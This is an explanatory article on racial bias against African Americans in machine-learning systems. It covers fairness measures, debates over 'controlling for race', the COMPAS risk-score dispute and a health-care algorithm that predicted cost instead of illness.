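# Racial bias against African Americans in machine learning: training data, classifiers and model outputs

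## How bias is measured, and what it means to control for race

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out rules. To make a program that spots abusive comments, engineers give it many comments that people have already sorted, and it adjusts itself until its answers match theirs. The resulting program is called a model. The text, images or recordings it learns from are its training corpus, and the answer given with each example is that example's label. A model that sorts inputs into categories, such as toxic and not toxic, is a classifier.

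In the United States, researchers and journalists have found that several machine learning systems make more errors on African Americans than on white Americans, or give them worse scores. These include a court risk score, software that selects patients for extra care, chest X-ray readers, face and speech recognition, toxicity filters, language models and hiring tools. Most of them took no racial category as an input. Much of the debate is therefore about how race affects their outputs, and whether gaps remain once researchers have "controlled for race", a phrase with at least four meanings.

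### Three findings that go by the name of bias

Sometimes "bias" means unequal error rates. A speech recogniser that gets one word in six wrong for white speakers and one in three wrong for Black speakers is biased in this sense. To measure these error rates, a researcher needs the right answers, which for speech recognition means a careful human transcript of every recording.

Bias sometimes means that a system treats matched inputs differently. The test for this is modeled on an earlier kind of experiment, in which people made the decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés to which they had randomly assigned typically Black or typically white names. The white names drew 50 percent more callbacks, as *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The test needs only two inputs that are alike apart from one signal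 of race, so researchers don't have to know which applicant would have done the job better.

Bias sometimes means unequal outcomes, as when a hiring tool passes half of the white applicants and under a third of the Black applicants. Researchers can measure this by counting outcomes for each group, without true answers or matched pairs.

A system can be biased in one of these senses but not in others. Suppose a hiring tool subtracts two points from every résumé with a Black-sounding name, but no applicant scores within two points of the cutoff. The matched test detects the penalty, even though it doesn't change the selection rates. Another tool might ignore names but favor applicants with a short commute to an office in a white suburb. It would pass the matched test on names and still select fewer Black applicants.

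### Where race enters when there is no race field

Race can affect every step that leads to a decision: collecting the data, labeling it, fitting the model, setting a threshold and using the output.

Police records include only people whom officers chose to stop or arrest. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* restates a result of Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) that if this choice was discriminatory, estimates of discrimination based on the records are biased, because encounters that ended without a stop are missing. If officers stop Black pedestrians on slight grounds and white pedestrians only on strong ones, for example, the white people in the records will have behaved more suspiciously on average. Equal use of force against both groups would then look even-handed when it is not.

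Labels reflect the judgment of whoever produced them. Developers often can't measure the outcome they care about directly, so they use a proxy, such as arrests for crimes or medical spending for illness. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, or one group gets less care for the same disease, the proxy's error differs between groups, and a model that predicts the proxy perfectly will reproduce that difference.

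In the model itself, race works through proxies, which are variables that carry information about race without naming it. Surnames can be proxies. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a set of lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), reports that about 90 percent of people with the surname Washington are Black and 98 percent of those with the surname Yoder are white. Training also favours larger groups when it minimises average error, because large errors on a group that supplies one example in twenty raise that average only slightly.

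Speech and writing are also proxies for race. African American English (AAE), which some authors call AAVE or AAL, is the rule-governed variety of English that many, though not all, African Americans speak. It differs in sound, vocabulary and grammar from mainstream American English, the variety that schools and broadcasters treat as standard. AAE speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "she at home", a feature linguists call the null copula. They can do this roughly where mainstream speakers could contract the verb, as in "she's at home", but not in "I know where she is". Another feature is habitual "be". "He be working" means that he works regularly, while "he working" means that he is working now. Software that treats both forms as errors loses this difference in meaning as well as the dialect.

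The threshold turns a score into a decision. Even a single cutoff for everyone wrongly flags different shares of two groups if their scores are spread differently. A judge, nurse or detective then acts on the output, perhaps more readily for some people than for others, and the record of that action becomes training data for the next model.

### The measures

The examples in this table are invented.

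| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common the predicted outcome is, as recorded, in a group | Police rearrest 40 of 100 released defendants: 40% |
| False positive rate | The share of true negatives that a system wrongly flags | Of the 60 without a rearrest, the score marks 15 as high-risk: 25% |
| False negative rate | The share of true positives that a system misses | Of the 40 with a rearrest, the score marks 10 as low-risk: 25% |
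| Calibration | People with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group | Of those who score 7, 60% of Black and 60% of white defendants have a rearrest |
| Word error rate | Words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the words actually spoken | "He be working late on Fridays" comes out as "he been working late Fridays": 2 errors in 6 words, 33% |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | A tool passes 30% of Black and 50% of white applicants: 0.6 |
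| Subgroup gap | The difference in error rate, score or selection rate between two groups | Error rates of 33% and 16%: 17 points |
| Confounder | A factor that differs between the groups and itself affects the result | Background noise, where one group's recordings have more of it |
| Matched comparison | A test in which two inputs are alike except for one signal of race | The same résumé, once under the name Emily and once under Lakisha |

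Base rates are calculated from recorded outcomes, which can differ from what people did. A rearrest rate misses people who commit crimes without being arrested and includes people who were arrested but did nothing. The false positive and false negative rates have different denominators, so a system can have a higher false positive rate for one group and a higher false negative rate for the other, even if it is calibrated. Both groups then have grounds for complaint. When base rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates. This conflict is at the centre of the dispute over the COMPAS court score.

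Word error rate weights every word equally, so missing a "not" raises it as much as missing an "um". The rate can exceed 100 percent because inserted words also count as errors.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but their legal standing is eroding. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 concluded that the guidelines' framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and the government's personnel office dropped its references to them from July 31. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, has been preparing to rescind its part. No final rule was out when the National Law Review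 published its article, which gave November 2026 as the projected date of final action and January 2027 as the effective date. The ratio still describes how unequally a tool selects, whatever the guidelines' legal status. It is also still unreliable for small groups. If a tool selects three of ten applicants from one group and five of ten from another, the difference may be luck.

### Four things called "controlling for race"

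Developers who say that a system controls for race often mean that race is not among its inputs. The system then can't use race directly, but it can still use surnames, postcodes, dialect or spending history as proxies, and it can still learn from labels that were skewed before training. Leaving race out also makes bias harder to find, because nobody can compute error rates by race without knowing people's race.

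Developers can also balance the training data by keeping or collecting as many examples from Black people as from white people. This helps when the original data had too few examples from one group. But if one group's photographs are blurred and the other's are sharp, the model will still perform unevenly. Similarly, if annotators mislabelled comments in AAE as rude, adding more comments labelled the same way reinforces the error.

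Researchers can compare subgroups within one race, for example Black speakers who use many features of AAE with Black speakers who use few. Because the racial category is constant, any difference must come from something that varies within the group. If the error rate rises with the number of dialect features, dialect or something that goes with it is part of the cause. The gap between Black and white speakers remains, because the features that cause errors are more common among Black speakers. The same method works with skin tone. Wasow and Sen's slides cite a finding that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do in Haiti, where most people identify as Afro or Black, whereas the categories explain more in Guatemala.

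In statistics, the most familiar meaning of "controlling for race" is comparing racial groups after matching on other variables. The analyst pairs Black and white patients of the same age and diagnosis, or puts age and diagnosis into a regression, and measures the gap that remains between the groups. Strictly speaking, this controls for variables other than race. A gap can remain because the system responds to race or to a proxy for it, because the analyst left out a variable that matters, or because an included variable was measured too coarsely. The analyst can't tell which of these is the cause from the size of the gap.

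### A worked example

Take an invented speech recogniser and sort its test recordings into clear and noisy ones.

| Speakers | Errors on clear recordings | Errors on noisy recordings | Share of noisy recordings | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| Black | 15% | 45% | 60% | 33% |

The weighted average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 for white speakers and 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 45 = 33 for Black speakers, a gap of 17 points.

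If the Black speakers kept their own error rates but had the white speakers' mix of recordings, their average would be 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 45 = 21 instead of 33. The mix of recordings therefore accounts for 12 points of the 17-point gap. The other 5 points, from 21 down to the white speakers' 16, remain when recordings of the same kind are compared. Reporting only the 17-point gap overstates the difference that would be left if everyone had equally good recordings. Saying that recording quality "explains most of the gap" is correct but leaves the other 5 points unexplained. They could come from dialect, from too few Black voices in the training corpus, or from differences in noise that sorting recordings into two groups doesn't capture. Research on real speech recognisers has faced the same uncertainty.

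The split has a single answer only because noise adds 30 points to both groups' error rates. If Black speakers' error rate on noisy recordings were 55 percent, the total gap would be 23 points. The mix of recordings would account for 16 of those points if calculated with Black speakers' error rates, and 12 if calculated with white speakers'. Both answers are valid. Published decompositions involve this kind of choice, and readers seldom notice it.

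The 12-point gap also depends partly on the software. It is the product of a 30-point penalty for noise and a 40-point difference in how often noise occurs. Halving the penalty would reduce the gap by 6 points, even with the same recordings.

### When the control variable is part of the problem

The Black speakers in the example had three times the share of noisy recordings, perhaps because of chance in the sampling, cheaper phones, or homes near a motorway that the city routed through a Black neighbourhood. If the motorway is the cause, recording quality is a result of earlier discrimination. Subtracting its effect from the gap then shows how the disadvantage reached the transcript, but a gap that is "explained" in this statistical sense is not necessarily justified.

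Courts have struggled for decades with what to control for when assessing claims of racial bias. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes Project Exile, a programme that moved gun cases from state courts in Norfolk and Richmond, Virginia, to federal court, where sentences were heavier. About 90 percent of the defendants were Black. The move also took cases from a jury pool that was about 75 percent African American to one that was about 10 percent. A defendant's claim of selective prosecution failed because he could not point to similarly situated white defendants whose cases had not been moved, and the court gave weight to the government's reply that it had targeted the cities with the most violent crime. Kohler-Hausmann objects that, after a history of segregation, those cities are nearly always the predominantly Black ones,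 so comparing only defendants from the same place removes the racial pattern in dispute.

There is a technical problem besides the moral one. In *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) warn against the common habit of adding a variable that lies on the path from cause to outcome and checking whether the effect disappears, because the result can be biased in either direction. Suppose Black applicants face obstacles on the way to a degree. Those who earn one may be more determined, on average, than white applicants with the same degree. If they are, and an employer hires the two groups at equal rates, a comparison that controls for education finds no discrimination even though the employer is passing over stronger candidates. Acharya and colleagues recommend estimating a controlled direct effect, the effect that remains when the intermediate variable is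 fixed at one value for everybody, and they set out the conditions under which that estimate is sound.

### Is race one separable cause?

Both matching and name-swapping assume that race can vary while other things stay the same. Statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether that assumption makes sense.

Researchers usually start from the potential outcomes framework, which defines the effect of a treatment on a unit u as Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), the unit's outcome with the treatment minus its outcome without it. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so researchers estimate the difference by randomising or matching. Race fits this framework badly, and Wasow and Sen's slides list three problems: nobody can assign race, everything else about a person comes after it, and the category is unstable.

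*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) treats the employer's perception of an applicant's race, rather than race itself, as the treatment. An experimenter can vary that perception, and it occurs at a specific moment. A study may then hold fixed whatever happened earlier, including schooling and criminal record. As a result, the measurement excludes past discrimination.

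Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a composite of elements such as skin colour, name, neighbourhood and dialect, so a study can focus on one that is relevant and changeable. They describe two study designs. One exposes a decision-maker to a racial cue, and the other uses variation within a single racial group. Most tests of machine learning systems use one of these designs.

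Kohler-Hausmann thinks these approaches misunderstand what race is. If racial categories are the product of slavery, segregation and law, then race is a system of social meanings, and an experiment that tries to isolate it isolates only its outward signs. She compares this to measuring the effect of being Germany as opposed to Uruguay while holding history, language and institutions constant, which leaves nothing recognisable as Germany to vary. She also objects to treating race as a bundle of separable elements, because each element gets its meaning from the others and may not have the same effect on its own. She calls audit studies "important and valuable", but in her view they are evidence of discrimination because we already hold that applicants with equal credentials deserve equal responses, a moral premise that randomisation does not supply.

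Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, examine how studies measure the effect of perceived race. In a study of prosecutors' charging decisions, the standard quantity is E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)], the average difference in charging when the prosecutor perceives the arrestee as Black (b) or white (w) and all other features x are the same. The researcher must decide whether x includes the criminal record that the prosecutor assumes the arrestee has. If seeing someone as Black partly consists in assuming things about his record, then holding that assumption fixed removes part of the treatment, which is perceived race. A researcher who holds it fixed anyway must be relying on a view about which reactions are unfair. Either way, the study depends on a theory of race or a theory of fairness, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state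 theirs.

The replies accept much of this but still defend the experiments. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, borrows an example from Kohler-Hausmann of a society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. Putting a cape on a commoner tests whether people on this pavement defer to rank, though it does not explain why Royals have their rank. The cape signals status, and the experimenter sets that signal to what it would be if the person's status were different. A name on a résumé works the same way if readers take it as a sign of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with a survey and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately Black in birth records but which respondents did not perceive that way.

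Weinberger grants that the choice of comparison is sometimes a question of values. If an employer fires a man for being married to a man, he can be compared with a woman married to a man, who would keep her job, or with a woman married to a woman, who would also lose hers. Facts about the man don't determine which comparison is the right test for sex discrimination.

Mossé and colleagues argue that race can be a cause even though nobody can change it without changing some of the traits that constitute it. In their view, race and its constituents belong to different levels of description, and explanations at the two levels do not compete. A bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red, even though nobody can change the redness without changing the shade. Researchers must still specify which lower-level traits count as constituents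 of race, and different specifications lead to different conclusions about whether discrimination occurred. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgment because the conditions for inferring a cause often fail for race.

The newest and most practical answer comes from Leavitt (2026), who argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that both camps wrongly treat "all else equal" as compulsory. A study can compare a Black and a white person who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. It can also let location vary with race as it typically does, and compare a Black person arrested in Brownsville with a white person arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side. Both comparisons are well-defined causal effects on the prosecutor, and the same randomised experiment can estimate either. The choice changed the result when Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on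 Spanish-language campaigning. Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate with all else equal, but a clear preference once the other traits varied as they do in real life.

*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also applies the critique to algorithmic fairness. It objects to fairness definitions that vary race while holding every other variable fixed. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) explains that some methods instead trace the effect of race along several paths and keep only the effects on paths that someone has judged fair. This makes the moral judgment explicit but doesn't remove the need for it.

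Software is easier to study than people in one respect, because an auditor can run the same résumé through a model twice, under two names, and observe both potential outcomes. If the model's answers vary at random, she can repeat the run a thousand times. A difference then proves that the model responds to the name, and the philosophical dispute does not weaken that finding. The test does not settle how much else should change along with the name. A hiring tool that ignores names but marks down applicants from certain postcodes will pass if the auditor keeps the address fixed, and fail if she varies it as addresses vary between Black and white Americans.

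## COMPAS: a court risk score and the problem of unequal base rates

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scores that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which became part of Equivant in 2017, created it in 1998, and courts in New York, Wisconsin, California and Florida have used it. The general recidivism score predicts a new misdemeanor or felony within two years, and a second score predicts violent crime. Both run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

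The scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Race is not among them, though some questions concern schooling and work, including how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The software groups the answers into subscales and adds them up with weights. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, give the formula for the violence score from the company's documentation. In slightly tidied form it is:

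violence score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Northpointe derived the COMPAS weights from data on past offenders and keeps them secret. COMPAS uses a weighted sum, which is simpler than most machine learning models, but the dispute over it applies to any score that predicts a recorded outcome.

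Courts consult risk scores at every stage of a criminal case, starting with setting bond, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in July 2016 that judges may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if they are also warned about the tool's limitations. Most of the public evidence on COMPAS comes from Broward County, Florida, which uses it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

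### ProPublica's count of the errors

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, describes how reporters studied the score. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to court and jail records up to April 2016. A spot check of 400 cases found errors in just under 4 percent. The reporters counted a defendant as a recidivist if he was booked into jail for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates.

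The reporters calculated error rates from data on 7,214 defendants, treating a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. The table is based on their published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
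| Rearrested, among those with medium or high scores | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested, among those with low scores | 35% | 29% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

ProPublica also ran a regression to see whether other differences between the groups explained the higher scores. It found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later rearrest. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony and not rearrested, the coefficients imply that the probability of such a score is about 18 percent if he is white and 26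 percent if he is Black.

### The developer's reply

Northpointe based its reply on the last two rows of the table. A judge can't know what a defendant will do, so the judge needs to know how often people with the same score are rearrested. By this standard the groups look similar. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that both recidivism scales are "equally accurate for blacks and whites".

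The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached the same conclusion in September 2016 in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed 5,278 of the Broward defendants using the standards that psychologists apply to educational tests. Rearrest rates were 29 percent for white defendants and 35 percent for Black defendants in the low-risk category, 53 and 56 percent in the medium one, and 73 and 75 percent in the high one. After they accounted for score, age and sex, race did not significantly improve the prediction of rearrest. In either group, a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who was not about 70 percent of the time.

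Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, but the county did apply the scales to these defendants, so the error rates describe what happened to them. They also argued that medium scores should not count as predictions of rearrest. With the reporters' cutoff, which counted both medium and high scores, their table shows false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. Counting only high scores lowered the rates to 14 and 5 percent, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio. They therefore confirmed the original finding while disputing that it was evidence of bias.

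### Why both sides could be right

The two sides had calculated different fractions from the same four counts. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the fractions constrain each other. Let p be a group's base rate, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Then

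FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the ratio of wrongly to correctly flagged people, gives the number of false positives. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

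Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group p is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 325 of them. A PPV of 0.6 means that two people are wrongly flagged for every three correctly flagged, so the score also flags about 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 43 percent. In the second group p is 0.4, so the score correctly flags 260 of the 400 who reoffend and wrongly flags about 173 of the 600 who do not, or 29 percent. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders, but people who do not reoffend are much more likely to be flagged in the first group.

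Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Within each group, a share v of the people with score v reoffend (calibration).
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

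All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's scores add up to its number of reoffenders, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software, if they assign probabilities.

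Neither result determines the size of the gap. In the example above, the false positive rates differ by 14 points. If the PPV were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the rates would be 7 and 5 percent. Unequal base rates make some conflict unavoidable, but the gap is large partly because COMPAS predicts rearrest only moderately well.

The results also do not determine which measure a court should equalise. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the PPV equal, would require their false negative rate to rise from 28 to about 70 percent. A court could instead equalise both error rates by setting different cutoffs for the two groups, but the probability of rearrest among flagged defendants would then differ by race. Chouldechova thinks it is better to give up equal PPVs in at least some cases.

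Her reason is that error rates directly affect punishment. Under a hypothetical rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average difference in penalty between groups, among people who do not reoffend, would be the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. With a range of 12 months and the Broward error rates, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened in practice, and found that the use of COMPAS in Broward County reduced confinement for all racial groups but widened the differences between them.

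### Did a data error produce the gap?

The original dataset contained a mistake that went unnoticed for three years. The reporters needed two years of follow-up, so they should have excluded everyone the county assessed after April 1, 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that they had excluded only the people without a new arrest. They had kept 998 recidivists assessed after that date, which inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36 to 45 percent. Northpointe had used the same data without noticing the mistake, as did Flores and colleagues.

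| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

Correcting the mistake does not change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who were not rearrested, and the mistake did not affect those people. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra recidivists had almost the same mix of scores as the others. The whole gap in error rates therefore remains. The correction weakens the developer's case more, because in the corrected data about half of the white defendants with medium or high scores were not rearrested, and the difference in PPV between the groups grows from four percentage points to six.

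### Age and criminal history

Black defendants in Broward County were younger than white defendants when they were assessed, with a median age of 27 against 33, and they tended to have longer criminal records. Younger people are rearrested more often, and COMPAS gives them higher scores. To test the effect of age alone, Rudin and colleagues used a rule that predicts rearrest only for people aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gaps for COMPAS are about 20 points, so the age rule reproduces roughly half of them. Rudin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a simple model using age and the number of prior offences was as unequal as COMPAS.

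Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she controlled for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The gap also appeared among people with few or no prior offences.

Rudin and colleagues doubt regressions of this kind because they mishandle age. The company's documentation describes a score that falls by the same amount with each year of age. To check this, the researchers reasoned that people with no record before the current arrest should have the lowest possible scores for their age, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the effect of age alone. That edge is bent, with the general score falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 until 50 and 0.021 after that.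 A regression that fits a straight line to this curve will misjudge the scores of young people, and since more of them are Black, some of the error can show up as an effect of race.

Chouldechova's regression uses a straight line for age. The regression that ProPublica published sorts defendants into three age bands, although Rudin and colleagues describe it as using a straight line too. The bands have a similar weakness, because a man of 26 and a man of 44 fall into the same one.

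After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues trained several models to predict the remainder of the score, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506 in the best model, and they concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known. This test is not very sensitive, because a modest increase for everyone in one group changes the average error very little. Criminal history did not predict the remainder well either. Much of it must come from answers that outsiders cannot see, including all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse, which could be proxies for race. Age and criminal history can account for a gap as large as the observed one, but while the formula is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether COMPAS also penalises Black defendants in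 some other way.

### Reoffending and rearrest

Flores and colleagues attribute the higher average scores of Black defendants to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism". If they are right, the identity implies that the difference in base rates accounts for 15 of the 21 percentage points between the groups' false positive rates. With the PPV and false negative rate of white defendants held fixed, raising the base rate from 39 to 51 percent raises the false positive rate from 23 to 38 percent. The remaining 6 points are the net effect of two other differences. COMPAS misses a smaller share of the Black defendants who are rearrested, which raises their false positive rate, and its flags are slightly more often correct for them, which lowers it. Both differences can also arise when more members of one group have high scores, so real differences in behaviour could in principle produce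 the entire gap.

However, the Broward data record arrests, which are a distorted measure of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people counted as false positives probably did reoffend. Flores and colleagues write elsewhere in their article that differences in rearrest rates describe "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", which is a weaker claim than saying that they reflect true differences in behaviour.

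Unequal policing could produce different false positive rates even if two groups reoffend at the same rate. Suppose 600 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, but police arrest 500 of them in the first group and 400 in the second. The recorded base rates are 50 and 40 percent, as in the earlier example, so a score with the same PPV and false negative rate in both groups would again have false positive rates of 43 and 29 percent.

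The developer's test would not reveal the problem. If the score is calibrated to arrests, and an offender's chance of arrest does not depend on his score, then among people with a 40 percent chance of rearrest, 48 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second would actually reoffend. The score would overstate the risk of the more heavily policed group relative to the other, yet pass every check against the arrest records. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute use those records in their calculations. If police instead solve fewer of the crimes committed by Black offenders, the distortion could run the other way, making the recorded difference too small.

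Violent crime offers a partial check, because police arguably have less discretion over whom to arrest for it than for drug or driving offences. ProPublica compared the violence score with new arrests for violent crime only, and found false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. The policing of minor offences therefore cannot be the only source of the gap. But the score relies on criminal history, which consists largely of earlier arrests and charges, so unequal policing in the past can raise a defendant's score even when the predicted outcome is violent crime.

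The score may also affect the arrests used to judge it. Barenstein cites Cowgill (2018), who used the same Broward data and found that bail decisions shift at the boundaries between risk categories and that longer detention before trial affects whether people reoffend. A high score could therefore change a defendant's later record by keeping him in jail.

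## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The data behind the COMPAS dispute record arrests rather than crimes, but hospitals record their patients' diagnoses and blood tests as well as their bills, so researchers can check a score against both illness and cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this for a widely used commercial score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same bills, but the Black patients were considerably sicker.

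### What the score was for

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated needs. The programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, in the hope of treating problems before they become emergencies. They are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product they studied, but Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Rooting Out AI's Biases* identifies its developer as Optum, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group.

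The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developer had deliberately left race out. The hospital in the study automatically put forward every patient who scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked whether the patients would benefit from the programme.

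The data cover 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, grouped by the race they reported to the hospital. All of them were insured, 71 percent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions doesn't measure their severity, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier research links that difference in HbA1c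 to 30 percent higher mortality.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many places Black patients lost because of the gap. They compared white patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

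The second figure measures the size of the gap, but it doesn't predict what a better score would achieve. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, whereas a real score has to use the previous year's claims. It also never replaced a healthy white patient with a sicker white one. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, 26.7 percent of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black.

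### How an accurate prediction understated need

The developer had trained the model to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did this well for both groups. At the median score, spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore close to calibrated for cost, much as COMPAS was for rearrest.

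However, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of active chronic conditions. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 percent more of these conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more.

Anna, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, are invented patients who both have diabetes, hypertension, heart failure and kidney disease. Anna sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $8,000 a year. Denise can't easily leave work for appointments, and her care costs $6,400. Last year's claims already show this difference, so a model that doesn't know either woman's race can correctly predict that it will continue. If the programme takes patients with predicted costs above $7,500, only Anna gets a nurse.

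More generally, suppose a group's spending is s dollars per condition. An accurate model gives a patient with H conditions a score of R = s × H, so patients with score R have H = R/s conditions. If spending per condition is $2,000 for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, then at a score of $8,000, white patients like Anna have four conditions and Black patients like Denise have five. A more accurate model would not close this gap, because the model already predicts spending correctly.

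Adding race to the inputs would also have done little. At the same score, Black patients cost only 3 or 4 percent more than white patients, so a model that included race but still predicted cost would have raised Black patients' scores by roughly that much.

### Why equally ill patients cost less

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Poverty can keep even insured people from getting care, because they may lack transport, child care or time off work. Race can also affect care more directly, through discrimination, poor communication or distrust of doctors.

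Their data can rule out some explanations but not others:

- **Lack of insurance** cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. Differences in what their plans covered still could.
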